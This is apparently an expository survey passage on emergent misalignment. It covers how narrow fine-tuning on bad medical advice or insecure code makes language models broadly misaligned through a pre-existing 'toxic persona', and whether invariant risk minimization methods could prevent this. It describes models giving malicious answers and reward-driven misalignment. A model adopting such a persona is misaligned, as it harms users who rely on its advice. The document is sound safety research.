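Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They needed a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved well, which was hard to make. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced broad misalignment. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not separate the two behaviours. When a sixth of the data was bad, the model still became broadly misaligned, and with less bad data it learned neither behaviour well.

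What worked was a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the original model gives the possible next tokens *a* the probabilities *P*₀(*a*), and the fine-tuned model gives them *P*(*a*), a common form is

KL(*P*₀ ‖ *P*) = Σₐ *P*₀(*a*) · log(*P*₀(*a*) / *P*(*a*)).

It is zero when the two models agree. If the original gives a kind word 90% and a cruel one 10%, and fine-tuning moves both to 50%, the divergence is 0.37 with natural logarithms. A KL penalty adds this quantity, multiplied by a weight λ, to the training loss:

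loss on the bad medical advice + λ · KL on text from other domains.

For the second term, Soligo and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the medical examples as parallel ones in domains such as finance, with both good and bad answers. The penalty keeps the model's token probabilities on this text close to what they were before fine-tuning, rather than training the model to give either kind of answer.

| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
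|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| One part bad medical advice to twelve parts good advice elsewhere | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a strong KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The model can therefore represent the narrow solution. However, some models trained with a weak penalty (a small λ) gave no misaligned answers to general questions but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. These models had learned the broad solution, and the penalty had only made its effect too small to notice. The comparisons below use models trained with a λ high enough to prevent this.

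Soligo and colleagues made a narrow and a broad solution with each of three methods: a rank-32 adapter, a rank-1 adapter and a single steering vector (a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity). All three methods acted on layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The researchers then compared the solutions' efficiency and stability.

A solution is efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small change to the model. The researchers scaled each solution by a range of factors and recorded its loss on the medical training data at each size. The broad solution usually reached its lowest loss at a smaller size than the narrow one, and in every pair its lowest loss was below the narrow solution's.

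For stability, they took the trained weights *x* and mixed in random noise *y* at right angles to them:

*x*′ = √(1 − ε²) · *x* + ε · *y*.

A larger ε replaces more of the solution with noise while keeping its size roughly the same, if *y* is as large as *x*. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the broad solution's.

Finally, models that had learned the narrow solution became broadly misaligned when training continued on bad medical advice alone, without the KL penalty. The loss therefore leads away from the narrow solution even when training starts there. This result is the most telling because it rules out the idea that training ends at the broad solution only because it finds that solution first.

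These findings show that the two rules do not fit the data equally well, as the idealised picture assumed. The narrow solution fits slightly worse, so its *D* is above zero, and more examples of bad medical advice increase its disadvantage. Oddly, the model that gives bad advice everywhere is better at giving bad medical advice. One possible explanation is that the narrow model needs an internal test for "is this medical?", and its loss is very high on the rare occasions when the test fails. Suppose the broad model always gives the example token a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. The narrow model gives it 0.7 in 95% of cases but only 0.01 in the rest, where its test fails. Its average loss is higher, at 0.57, although it does better on nearly every example. However, language models recognise medical questions easily, so there is no obvious reason for the test to fail even 5% of the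 time.

The broad solution takes only a small change in the weights, but it changed the model's output about twice as much as the narrow one, measured by KL divergence from the original model, on both medical and general questions. This is what one would expect if the model already had a representation of misalignment and fine-tuning only had to strengthen it. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) similarly summarises Soligo's group as arguing that the broad solution is more stable, has a lower loss and is more influential in the pre-training distribution.

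Training repeatedly on very few examples sometimes produced a narrowly misaligned model instead of a broadly misaligned one. This happened with about four examples for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 adapter. This result fits the compression account, in which memorising a handful of examples can be simpler than learning a general rule. Training on so few examples is not a practical remedy, because these models gave bad medical advice much less often and in some cases gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

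### Persona features

A persona is the leading candidate for the representation that fine-tuning amplifies. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for one inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from activity on pre-training text, not from the fine-tuning data.

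The OpenAI researchers ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad answers and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added each feature to the original model's activity and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activity. Ten features stood out for their effect on behaviour. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models better behaved. Several of the others respond to sarcasm and satirical bad advice.

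This gives the persona reading a mechanism, in which training strengthens a feature that makes the bad answers more probable and also affects answers on every other subject. Three further results support the idea that this route is easy for training to take.

Reinforcement learning also caused emergent misalignment in OpenAI's o3-mini. The model wrote its own answers instead of training on bad examples, and a grader rewarded the inaccurate ones. A single score carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment must be "easy to specify". Reversing misalignment also took little data. Training a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and the same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned from bad examples as the normal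 version, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning works mainly by erasing that training.

Wang and colleagues found their features by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* finds its directions using only the original model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same answer twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing them as cautious, so the difference in internal activity must come from the description of the speaker. The directions found this way for four unrelated domains overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, and removing them during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment.

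Moving the weights along related persona directions also raised the loss more steeply than moving along random ones, with about seven times the curvature. High curvature means that a small step has a large effect, which agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding on efficiency. Their finding on stability doesn't contradict this result, because they tested the loss on medical data around a finished solution.

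The evidence from the first step of training is weaker. A first step on insecure code raised the relative probability of misaligned answers more than a step on the same code with an educational purpose, but only by about 7%. A step on harmless chat raised it more than either. The study also started from an instruction-trained model, so it can't establish that the persona comes from pre-training.

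### Tracing the persona to its sources

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find the texts that gave rise to the persona. They repeated the search for features in four open models and found features with similar effects. In Gemma 3 27B, adding one feature, for requests that the assistant play an "evil" or "uncensored" character, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never caused misalignment.

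Next they ran the models on a million web documents and ranked them by how strongly each document activated each feature. Stories about villains, accounts of domination and cynical opinion pieces ranked highest. Because the models' pre-training data are secret, the ranking shows what sort of text activates the features but can't identify the texts that created them.

Fine-tuning on such text mostly failed to bring out the persona, even though the text may be the persona's source. The researchers gave each document a suitable user prompt, cleaned up the web formatting and trained three models on them. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.58%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. They then had GPT-4o mini write new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents. These raised misalignment in Gemma 3 27B to 10.42%, with incoherence just under 10%. Pairs inspired by random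 documents reached only 3.96% in the same model, so the subject matter contributed as well as the format.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the role of assistant rather than teaching the model a new one. If so, a villain's monologue would be poor training data, because the villain is not answering a user. But the experiment changed both the question-and-answer structure and the machine-written wording, so either could explain the result.

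Other studies of human-written data do not settle whether broad misalignment requires machine wording. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports broad misalignment in models trained on chemistry answers that people wrote on the website StackOverflow. The most upvoted answers also caused it, though less than the most downvoted ones, so bad content can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data misaligned the normal GPT-4o only when it also made the model incoherent. Once they excluded incoherent models, misalignment was below 1% for every such dataset. The StackOverflow result may be a similar side effect of damage to the model.

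### Looking for a better solution at the same loss

The KL penalty imposes the narrow solution, but ordinary training might also reach a good solution if it took a different path. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest alignment gap among those pairs.

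The gap was 16 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but only 4 points on 200 general questions and 1.5 on 320 questions about harmful subjects, so most of the apparent gain was noise. Across the runs, models with a lower loss on the financial data tended to behave worse elsewhere (the correlation between loss and alignment on the 320 questions was 0.84). The researchers used one model and one dataset, and varied only the schedule. The pattern is still what one would expect from the results of Soligo and colleagues, since their narrow solutions had a higher loss.

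### How far the broad rule reaches

So far we have treated the broad rule as "bad for every prompt", but real models are not that uniform. In experiments by Li and colleagues, misalignment decreased as prompts got further from the training data. The original models showed almost no such trend (average rank correlation −0.07), so a tendency for nearby prompts to draw harmful answers from any model can't explain it alone. The researchers reported each correlation for the layer where it was strongest, which makes the results look somewhat stronger, but the trend appeared in many layers.

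They also rewrote datasets without changing their content. Bad medical advice became code that returned the same wrong conclusions, and insecure code became a reply to someone asking for programming advice. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average on Betley's questions. Similarity predicts this result, because Betley's questions resemble requests for advice more than requests for code.

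Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from particular data, and that no single "misalignment direction" explains it. In Olmo-3.1-32B, removing the direction found after training on insecure code raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3% for a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced it to 1.3%. However, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared the most important attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in several misaligned models and found that three of the top five were in the same place in every model. Both findings could hold, since models could share some attention heads without sharing a direction.

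Reddy and colleagues found a related link in gradients, the changes to the weights that an example would cause in training. They compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In a fine-tuned Mistral model, the gradient of a random insecure example was closer to those of the harmful answers than the gradient of a random secure example was 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not much better than chance. These models were already misaligned, so the result does not show why they became misaligned.

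Similarity and personas are less opposed as explanations than the dispute suggests. Both locate the cause in what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

### What this means for the analogy

Many methods against spurious correlations rely on finding a feature that is more predictive in some parts of the training data than in others. Dividing the bad medical advice into environments, such as one for each medical topic, doesn't help these methods distinguish the narrow rule from the broad one, because both rules fit every environment. If the broad rule has a slightly lower loss, as Soligo and colleagues found, such a method may even select it. Pre-training makes the broad rule easy to learn, and this remains true however the fine-tuning data is divided.

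A defender of the analogy can reply that simplicity also explains why classifiers learn shortcuts. In the joined images of Shah and colleagues, the digit predicted the label no better than the vehicle did, but the networks used the digit because it was easier to learn. Grass may likewise be easier to recognise than the shape of a cow. A digit is easy to learn because it is visually simple, and a persona because it is familiar from pre-training, but in both cases the learner adopts the easiest rule that fits the training data.

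The reply gives good support to the claim that the two failures have the same cause, but much less to the claim that the same methods will work. A purely harmful training set should be compared to the joined images rather than the waterbirds, because like the joined images it contains no exceptions to the shortcut. On the datasets of Shah and colleagues, combining several networks and training on deliberately altered inputs, two standard ways to make networks more robust, both failed to overcome the bias.

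The KL penalty succeeded because it used text from other domains and the original model's predictions on that text, neither of which the narrow data contain. No one had to write desired answers, but someone had to decide that the original model's behaviour outside medicine was worth keeping.

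## Invariant risk minimization and its theoretical critics

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to separate core features from spurious ones without labels from the test domain. It relies on the spurious correlation differing in strength between environments while the link between the core feature and the label stays the same. Theorists have since worked out the conditions under which IRM succeeds, and a narrow fine-tuning set meets few of them.

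### The two-level problem

Arjovsky and colleagues split a model into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a predictor *w* turns the features into an output. Let *R*ₑ(*w*∘Φ) be the model's average loss, or risk, in environment *e*. IRM solves

minimise Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w*∘Φ) over Φ and *w*,

subject to the condition that in every training environment *e*, no other predictor on top of Φ has a lower risk than *w*.

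The problem has two levels because checking the condition means solving a separate minimisation in each environment. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, the condition has a simpler form. The best predictor depends only on the average label for each value of the features, so the condition requires

E₁[*Y* | Φ(*X*) = *h*] = E₂[*Y* | Φ(*X*) = *h*]

for every feature value *h* that occurs in both environments. Suppose Φ reports only the background, and grass means "cow" 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other. No single predictor is then the best in both countries, so IRM rejects this Φ. If a value occurs in only one environment, the condition says nothing about it, which causes trouble later.

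### A linear example

A small regression problem, adapted from Arjovsky and colleagues, shows the idea in numbers. The task is to predict *Y* from *X*₁ and *X*₂, where

*X*₁ has variance *s*,
*Y* = *X*₁ + noise of variance *s*,
*X*₂ = *Y* + noise of variance 1.

*X*₁ is the core feature because it causes *Y*. *X*₂ is only an effect of *Y*, and something else might determine it in a new environment. The two training environments have *s* = 1 and *s* = 4.

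Least squares treats *X*₁ and *X*₂ as two estimates of *Y*. Their errors have variances *s* and 1, so the best combination weights *X*₁ by 1/(*s* + 1) and *X*₂ by *s*/(*s* + 1).

| Inputs used | Weights when *s* = 1 | Weights when *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ and *X*₂ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/5 and 4/5 |
| *X*₂ alone | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| *X*₁ alone | 1 | 1 |

Only *X*₁ used by itself has the same best weight in both environments, so it is the invariant choice. Always predicting zero is also invariant, but it has twice the risk.

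Ordinary ERM training pools the data and gives *X*₁ a weight of 2/7 and *X*₂ a weight of 5/7. Its mean squared errors in the two training environments are 0.59 and 0.84, compared with 1 and 4 for *X*₁ alone. But if something fixes *X*₂ at one million in a new environment, the ERM predictions are off by about 700,000, while the predictions from *X*₁ are as accurate as before.

### From IRM to IRMv1

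Solving the two-level problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. An obvious candidate is the squared distance between *w* and the best predictor in each environment. For squared error and a linear predictor, the best one is

*w*ₑ = Eₑ[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ Eₑ[Φ*Y*].

This distance works poorly as a penalty. In the linear example, suppose the features are *X*₁ and *cX*₂ and the predictor is (1, 0), which ignores the second feature. The squared distance is then (*s*/(*s* + 1))² · (1 + 1/*c*²). As *c* shrinks towards zero, the representation approaches the invariant one, but the penalty grows without limit and then drops to zero at exactly *c* = 0, so gradual training would never reach the invariant representation.

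Multiplying out the inverse removes the jump. The new penalty, ‖Eₑ[ΦΦᵀ]*w* − Eₑ[Φ*Y*]‖², is smooth and equals zero exactly when *w* is optimal. It is, up to a constant factor, the squared norm of the gradient of the risk with respect to *w*.

One loophole remains. A model could shrink Φ and enlarge *w* by the same factor, which would leave its outputs unchanged but reduce the penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing *w*. Since Φ can absorb any linear predictor, they set *w* to the number 1 and let Φ be the whole model. The result is IRMv1:

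minimise Σₑ [ *R*ₑ(Φ) + λ · (d*R*ₑ(*w*·Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1)² ].

The penalty measures whether scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would lower the loss in one environment. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss.

For the model *aX*₁ + *bX*₂ in the linear example, the derivative is

2 · ( *s* · [(*a* + *b*)² + *b*² − *a* − 2*b*] + *b*² ).

This is a straight line in *s*, so it can be zero at both *s* = 1 and *s* = 4 only if the bracket and *b*² are both zero. That leaves *b* = 0 and *a* = 0 or 1, and the ordinary loss is lower at *a* = 1. IRMv1 therefore finds the right answer if λ is large enough. For the ERM weights, the derivative is +0.61 in one environment and −0.61 in the other. These cancel in the pooled data, so a developer who shuffles the environments together can't see the problem. The result is sensitive to λ, because *X*₁ alone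 scores better than the ERM weights only when λ exceeds about 4.8.

### Penalising differences in risk

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare the risks themselves. Their method V-REx minimises

Σₑ *R*ₑ(*f*) + β · Var(*R*₁, …, *R*ₘ),

where *m* is the number of environments and β sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is to prepare for larger shifts of the kind already seen in training. If a model's risk is 0.2 in one environment and 0.3 in another, a further shift of the same kind and size would raise it to 0.4. A model with equal risks would not get worse.

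Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks across environments can identify the causes of *Y*. Their theorem assumes a linear system in which the model's inputs include all the causes of *Y* and the noise in *Y* has constant variance. It also requires environments that fix each input at three different values. A wrong model's risk is a quadratic function of the value at which an input is fixed, so it can equal a given number at no more than two values and cannot be the same at all three.

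The assumption about noise is essential. In the linear example, the risk of *aX*₁ + *bX*₂ is *s* · [(1 − *a* − *b*)² + (1 − *b*)²] + *b*², which is the same in both environments only if *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. With a large β, V-REx therefore uses only the spurious feature, *X*₂. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method does poorly, and IRM does well, when the noise in *Y* varies between environments. It varies in text, because some kinds of text are much harder to predict than others for reasons unrelated to persona. Equalising the loss on code and on medical advice could simply make the model worse at whichever is easier.

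### What could serve as an environment

A single narrow dataset, such as the 6,000 insecure-code examples, is one environment, and with one environment IRM is the same as ERM. Suppose *w*∘Φ has the lowest risk of all models on that dataset. Then no other predictor on top of Φ can do better, so *w*∘Φ satisfies IRM's condition. Since it also minimises the objective, it solves the IRM problem. V-REx also reduces to ERM, because it penalises the variance of risk across environments, which is zero when there is only one.

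A developer would therefore have to divide the data or add to them.

| Candidate environments | Does the bad persona's strength vary? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random halves of the insecure code | No | Both halves follow the same distribution |
| Types of security flaw | No | Every example fits the bad persona |
| Insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice | Hardly | The persona is what the datasets share |
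| Insecure code with and without an educational purpose | Yes | Someone must already suspect the persona |
| Insecure code and ordinary chat | Yes | The prompts hardly overlap |

Arjovsky and colleagues warn about splitting data at random. Splitting by type of flaw fails for the same reason as splitting medical advice by topic. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trace the problem to the curator's intention, a common cause of the task and the persona, which makes every example express both.

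Combining several harmful datasets would be counterproductive, because a method that selects stable predictors would tend to keep the malicious persona. "Answer as a malicious person would" predicts the answers in every dataset, whereas "write code with security holes" predicts them only in the code dataset.

For IRM to reject the broad rule in favor of a useful one, the share of bad answers has to vary across environments together with something in the prompt. The broad rule ignores the input, so it corresponds to a representation that is the same for every prompt. IRM accepts such a representation if the share of bad answers is equal in every environment, and in purely harmful data it is always 100%. If the developer instead mixed good and bad answers at random, half and half in one environment and nine to one in another, the share would vary, but no feature of the prompt would explain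 the difference, and no useful rule would be invariant.

Adding ordinary chat achieves this, and the nearest existing practice is interleaving, one of the five safeguards that Kaczér and colleagues tested. But with interleaving, the broad rule already raises the training loss that ERM minimises. IRM's condition adds little, because it compares only feature values that occur in both environments, and a representation that recognises code never gives a code prompt and a chat prompt the same value. In a related point about the misalignment that remains, Mai and Kaczér argue that general safety data cannot break the link between the fine-tuning context and bad answers, because the data never pair that context with an aligned answer.

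The educational version of the insecure code is the most promising second environment because it keeps the task and changes the persona. But Betley's group created it only after discovering emergent misalignment. To build an equivalent for a new dataset, a developer would have to guess which persona the answers suggest and write a request that makes those answers innocent.

### How many environments IRM needs

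Even if the training environments are suitable, there may be too few of them. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models with *d* inputs and a representation of rank *r*, which keeps *r* independent combinations of the inputs. A predictor that is invariant across at least *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* sufficiently different training environments is invariant in every environment. For *d* = 1,000 and *r* = 10, the guarantee requires 1,090 environments.

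In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) give a sharper result for classification. In their model the label *y* is +1 or −1. The core features are normally distributed with mean *y*·μ_c and the spurious features with mean *y*·μₑ, where μ_c is the same in every environment and μₑ varies. The input is a linear function of both sets of features, the features can be recovered from the input, and the amount of data is unlimited. Let *E* be the number of environments and *d*ₛ the number of spurious dimensions.

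- If *E* > *d*ₛ, then apart from degenerate cases, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's condition with a non-zero predictor ignores the spurious features.
- If *E* ≤ *d*ₛ and the means μₑ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the condition, uses spurious features and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor. IRM therefore prefers it.

The proof of the second part combines spurious clues into one that looks stable. Suppose the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky both predict cows. Their means are (2, 1) in one country and (1, 2) in another, and each has independent noise of variance 1. Each clue alone is stronger in one country than in the other, but their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both, so the best weight on the sum is the same in both countries. This would fail if there were a third country with means of (1, 1), because no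 combination of the two clues is equally predictive in all three. In general, each environment adds one equation that the combination must satisfy, and a solution exists as long as there are no more equations than spurious dimensions.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy the condition and make fewer errors in training than the best invariant predictor. This can happen when the combined clue separates the classes better than the core features do and neither class is far more common than the other.

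In fine-tuning, the number of environments needed depends on how many dimensions a persona has. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report that the largest singular value of their fine-tuning updates is much larger than the second, which suggests a single dominant direction, and they cite earlier work that found a rank-1 persona. If the persona had only one dimension (*d*ₛ = 1), two environments would be enough, and insecure code with and without an educational purpose might serve as those two.

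That count is probably too low. An update from one dataset shows which direction training used, but training may use another if that one is blocked. Wang's group at OpenAI found ten features with a marked effect on misalignment in GPT-4o, and Wichers and colleagues found that a model learned praise and false agreement as separate habits. Ten independent dimensions would require eleven environments, each with a different pattern of persona strengths, and no standard dataset comes close to providing them.

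### Failure in non-linear models

Language models are not linear, and Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more discouraging theorem for the non-linear case. It keeps the same model of the data but lets the input be any function of the features from which one can recover them. The theorem states that some model has three properties:

- its IRM penalty is close to zero, and shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious dimensions grows;
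- it agrees with the best invariant predictor on nearly all the training data;
- in any environment whose mean is far enough from the training means, it agrees with the ERM solution on nearly every input.

If the spurious correlation reverses in that new environment, the model can be wrong more than 95% of the time.

The proof constructs a model using a ball around the mean of the spurious features in each training environment, large enough to hold almost all of that environment's examples. The model uses only the core features inside the balls and all features outside them. In high dimensions, random points lie at a nearly constant distance from their mean, so very few training examples fall outside. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and a radius about 22% larger than that typical distance, the share outside is at most about 3 in 100 trillion. Almost all examples from a more distant environment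 fall outside the balls, so the model uses the spurious features on them.

This theorem shows that the objective permits a bad solution, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, also point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the model can in effect memorise them. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their own results to V-REx and similar methods. They don't propose a fix, but call for a new formulation of invariant prediction.

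The lack of overlap is realistic for fine-tuning, since requests for Python functions and questions about marriage have little in common. A language model could also give aligned answers to inputs similar to the interleaved examples and adopt a bad persona elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* documents something close to this in models trained on a mixture of harmful and benign data. Those models came from ordinary training, but the theorem implies that an IRM penalty would not necessarily have penalized them.

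### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 can fail even when two environments contain all the necessary information. Arjovsky and colleagues had tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a task in which a network classifies handwritten digits whose colour is a spurious clue. Kamath and colleagues study a simplified version in which the label *Y*, the digit *X*₁ and the colour *X*₂ each take the value +1 or −1. The digit disagrees with the label with probability α in every environment, while the colour disagrees with the label with probability βₑ, which varies between environments.

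IRMv1 with a very large λ learns to use only the digit when α = 0.25 and the colour error rates are 0.1 and 0.2, but not when α = 0.1 and the colour error rates are 0.2 and 0.25. The table gives each model's output when the digit is +1 (the outputs for −1 mirror these) and its loss, which is half the squared error.

| | Output, colour +1 | Output, colour −1 | Training losses | Loss when colour is wrong 90% of the time |
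|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, even though the digit is the better clue in both training environments. This happens because its penalty depends on only one average per environment, whereas full IRM requires each output value to equal the average label of the examples that receive it. When digit and colour are both +1, the average label is about 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second, so an output of 0.96 is slightly too high. When they disagree, the averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so an output of 0.29 is too low. The two errors cancel exactly in both environments, so the penalty is zero.

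Adding more environments with colour error rates below 0.28 doesn't help in this case, because IRMv1 keeps selecting the same model. The derivative in the penalty is linear in βₑ, so a model that makes it zero at two error rates makes it zero at all of them. The theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse than ERM here. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these error rates, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM but did not do clearly worse.

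This failure occurs only when the core feature is accurate, with α below about 0.146 (or, by symmetry, above 0.854), and the spurious feature is also fairly accurate. Narrow fine-tuning data probably meet both conditions, since the domain of the prompt and the persona each predict the answers almost without exception.

The averaging is also a bigger problem for language models than for a classifier with one output. IRMv1 would multiply the scores of all possible next tokens by the same number, which raises or lowers the model's confidence in all its predictions together. The penalty then measures only whether the model is too confident on average in an environment. A model could be too sure of malicious phrasing and not sure enough of Python syntax, and still have a penalty of zero.

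Kamath and colleagues recommend practical algorithms with non-linear predictors *w*, which would check more than one average. They also suggest relaxing the condition so that *w* only has to come within a small ε of the best risk in each environment. In a finite sample no two correlations are exactly equal, so a strict condition may leave only the model that always predicts zero. In one of their examples, changes of at most 0.005 in the error rates were enough to leave only that model. They leave open how to implement the relaxed condition.

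### The right invariance, the wrong predictor

Full IRM can also select a poor predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem in which *X*₁ and *X*₂ are each −1, 0 or 1, and in every environment the average label is 0.3*X*₁ given *X*₁ and 0.3*X*₂ given *X*₂. Each feature is therefore invariant on its own, but no predictor that uses both is. The only relevant difference between the environments is how often *X*₂ is 0, which a parameter θ controls. The loss is always 0.47 when using *X*₁ and 0.47 + 0.09θ when using *X*₂.

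If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects *X*₂. When θ approaches its maximum of 1/3, *X*₂ is almost always 0 and the loss rises to 0.50, no better than always predicting zero. IRM finds the correct set of invariant predictors but selects the one with the higher worst-case loss. Requiring the joint distribution of features and labels to be the same in every environment would prevent this, but Kamath and colleagues consider that too strict because it is impossible when label frequencies differ between environments.

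A fine-tuning set can easily support several stable rules. For example, "bad if the question is medical" and "bad if the prompt follows the dataset's template" might predict the answers equally well in every environment. Which rule the model learns then depends on the training loss. That loss is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, since it favoured the broad solution in Soligo and colleagues' experiments.

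Kamath and colleagues prove that invariance carries over to new environments under certain conditions. If the possible inputs and labels are finite in number and the environments depend on a parameter through an analytic function (one that a power series can describe), then for almost any two training environments, every predictor that is invariant across both is invariant across the whole family. Continuous dependence alone is not enough. The proportions in which a developer mixes two datasets are such a parameter, but the guarantee covers only other mixtures of the same two datasets, and a question about boredom may appear in neither.

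### A complementary kind of invariance

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure of IRMv1 to the indirect way IRM makes environments agree. IRM requires the average label in each environment to match the model's output. It never compares environments directly, so they agree only because they share this target. When *w* is linear, the condition for squared error weakens to Eₑ[*fY*] = Eₑ[*f*²], where *f* is the model's output. The right-hand side now also depends on the environment, so the environments no longer share a target.

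Their alternative, MRI, reverses the roles of output and label. It requires the average output for each label, Eₑ[*f* | *Y*], to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires

E₁[*fY*] = E₂[*fY*],

and so on for further environments. This compares the environments directly.

Huh and Baidya prove that for linear models, MRI-v1 removes every spurious feature if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the average products of spurious features and label differ enough between environments. They assume that the distributions of the label and of the core features do not change. The core part of Eₑ[*fY*] is then the same in every environment, so the spurious part must be too. Each environment beyond the first adds one linear equation, and with enough equations, the only solution gives every spurious feature zero weight. Because the equations are linear,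 the problem has a single optimum, whereas IRMv1 has several and may converge to the wrong one.

No method wins everywhere, as one can see by imposing each constraint strictly on the two small problems above.

| Method | Linear example | Digits and colours, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Uses *X*₁ alone (correct) | Relies on colour more than ERM |
| V-REx | Uses *X*₂ alone | Uses the digit alone (correct) |
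| MRI-v1 | Always predicts zero | Uses the digit alone (correct) |

MRI-v1 fails on the linear example because the variance of *Y* differs between the environments, which violates its assumption. Huh and Baidya acknowledge this restriction and add that both IRM and MRI need environments that overlap substantially. Neither method did much better than ERM on image collections without that overlap.

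A single dataset provides no equations. Pairing insecure code with ordinary chat violates the assumption of a fixed label distribution. If the label is "bad" or "aligned", each dataset contains only one label, so the two have no label in common to compare. The code datasets with and without an educational purpose fit much better, because the same answers appear in both.

### Similar environments and low training loss

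Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, show that the IRMv1 penalty can be small simply because the model fits its training data well. Their theorem assumes that the risk is never negative and that its derivative with respect to *w* changes at a rate of at most a constant *L*. If the total training risk is at most δ, then the penalty in each environment is at most 2*L*δ.

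A smooth function close to its lower bound cannot be steep. If the derivative is *g*, a step of size |*g*|/*L* downhill lowers the risk by at least *g*²/(2*L*). Since the risk cannot fall below zero, *g*² is at most 2*L* times the current risk. With *L* = 1 and a total risk of 0.01, the penalty is at most 0.02, whichever features the model uses.

This is most likely when the environments are similar, so that one spurious feature works well in all of them, and when the model has more than enough parameters to fit every example. Yoshida and Slavakis tested the effect of similarity on a linear problem much like the one above, in which a number sets the spread of the core feature in each environment. They kept this number at 0.2 in one environment and lowered it from 2 to 1 to 0.6 in the other, making the two more similar. IRMv1's error in the core weights rose from 0.49 to 0.80 to 1.42.

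Their repair starts by changing the order of two operations. IRMv1 averages the derivative over all examples and then squares it, so positive and negative values cancel. The new penalty squares the derivative for each example and then averages:

*J*ₑ = Eₑ[ (dℓ(*w*·Φ(*x*), *y*)/d*w* at *w* = 1)² ].

This is at least as large as the old penalty. Averaging over examples also makes it possible to extrapolate to imaginary, more extreme environments, as Krueger and colleagues do with risks. One version, v-IRMv1, penalises the sum of the *J*ₑ and their variance, while the other, mm-IRMv1, uses the worst case over weighted combinations in which some weights may be negative. In the hardest of the three settings, mm-IRMv1 reduced the error from 1.42 to 1.01, but v-IRMv1 was more stable on image data.

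However, the new penalty is no longer zero for the correct predictor. In the linear example, the penalty for using *X*₁ alone is 4*s*², or 4 in one environment and 64 in the other, because individual predictions still have errors. It therefore penalizes noise as well as spurious features. Yoshida and Slavakis describe other fixes, including a Bayesian version meant to reduce overfitting, one that limits how much information the representation keeps, and one that prunes the network so that it cannot fit everything.

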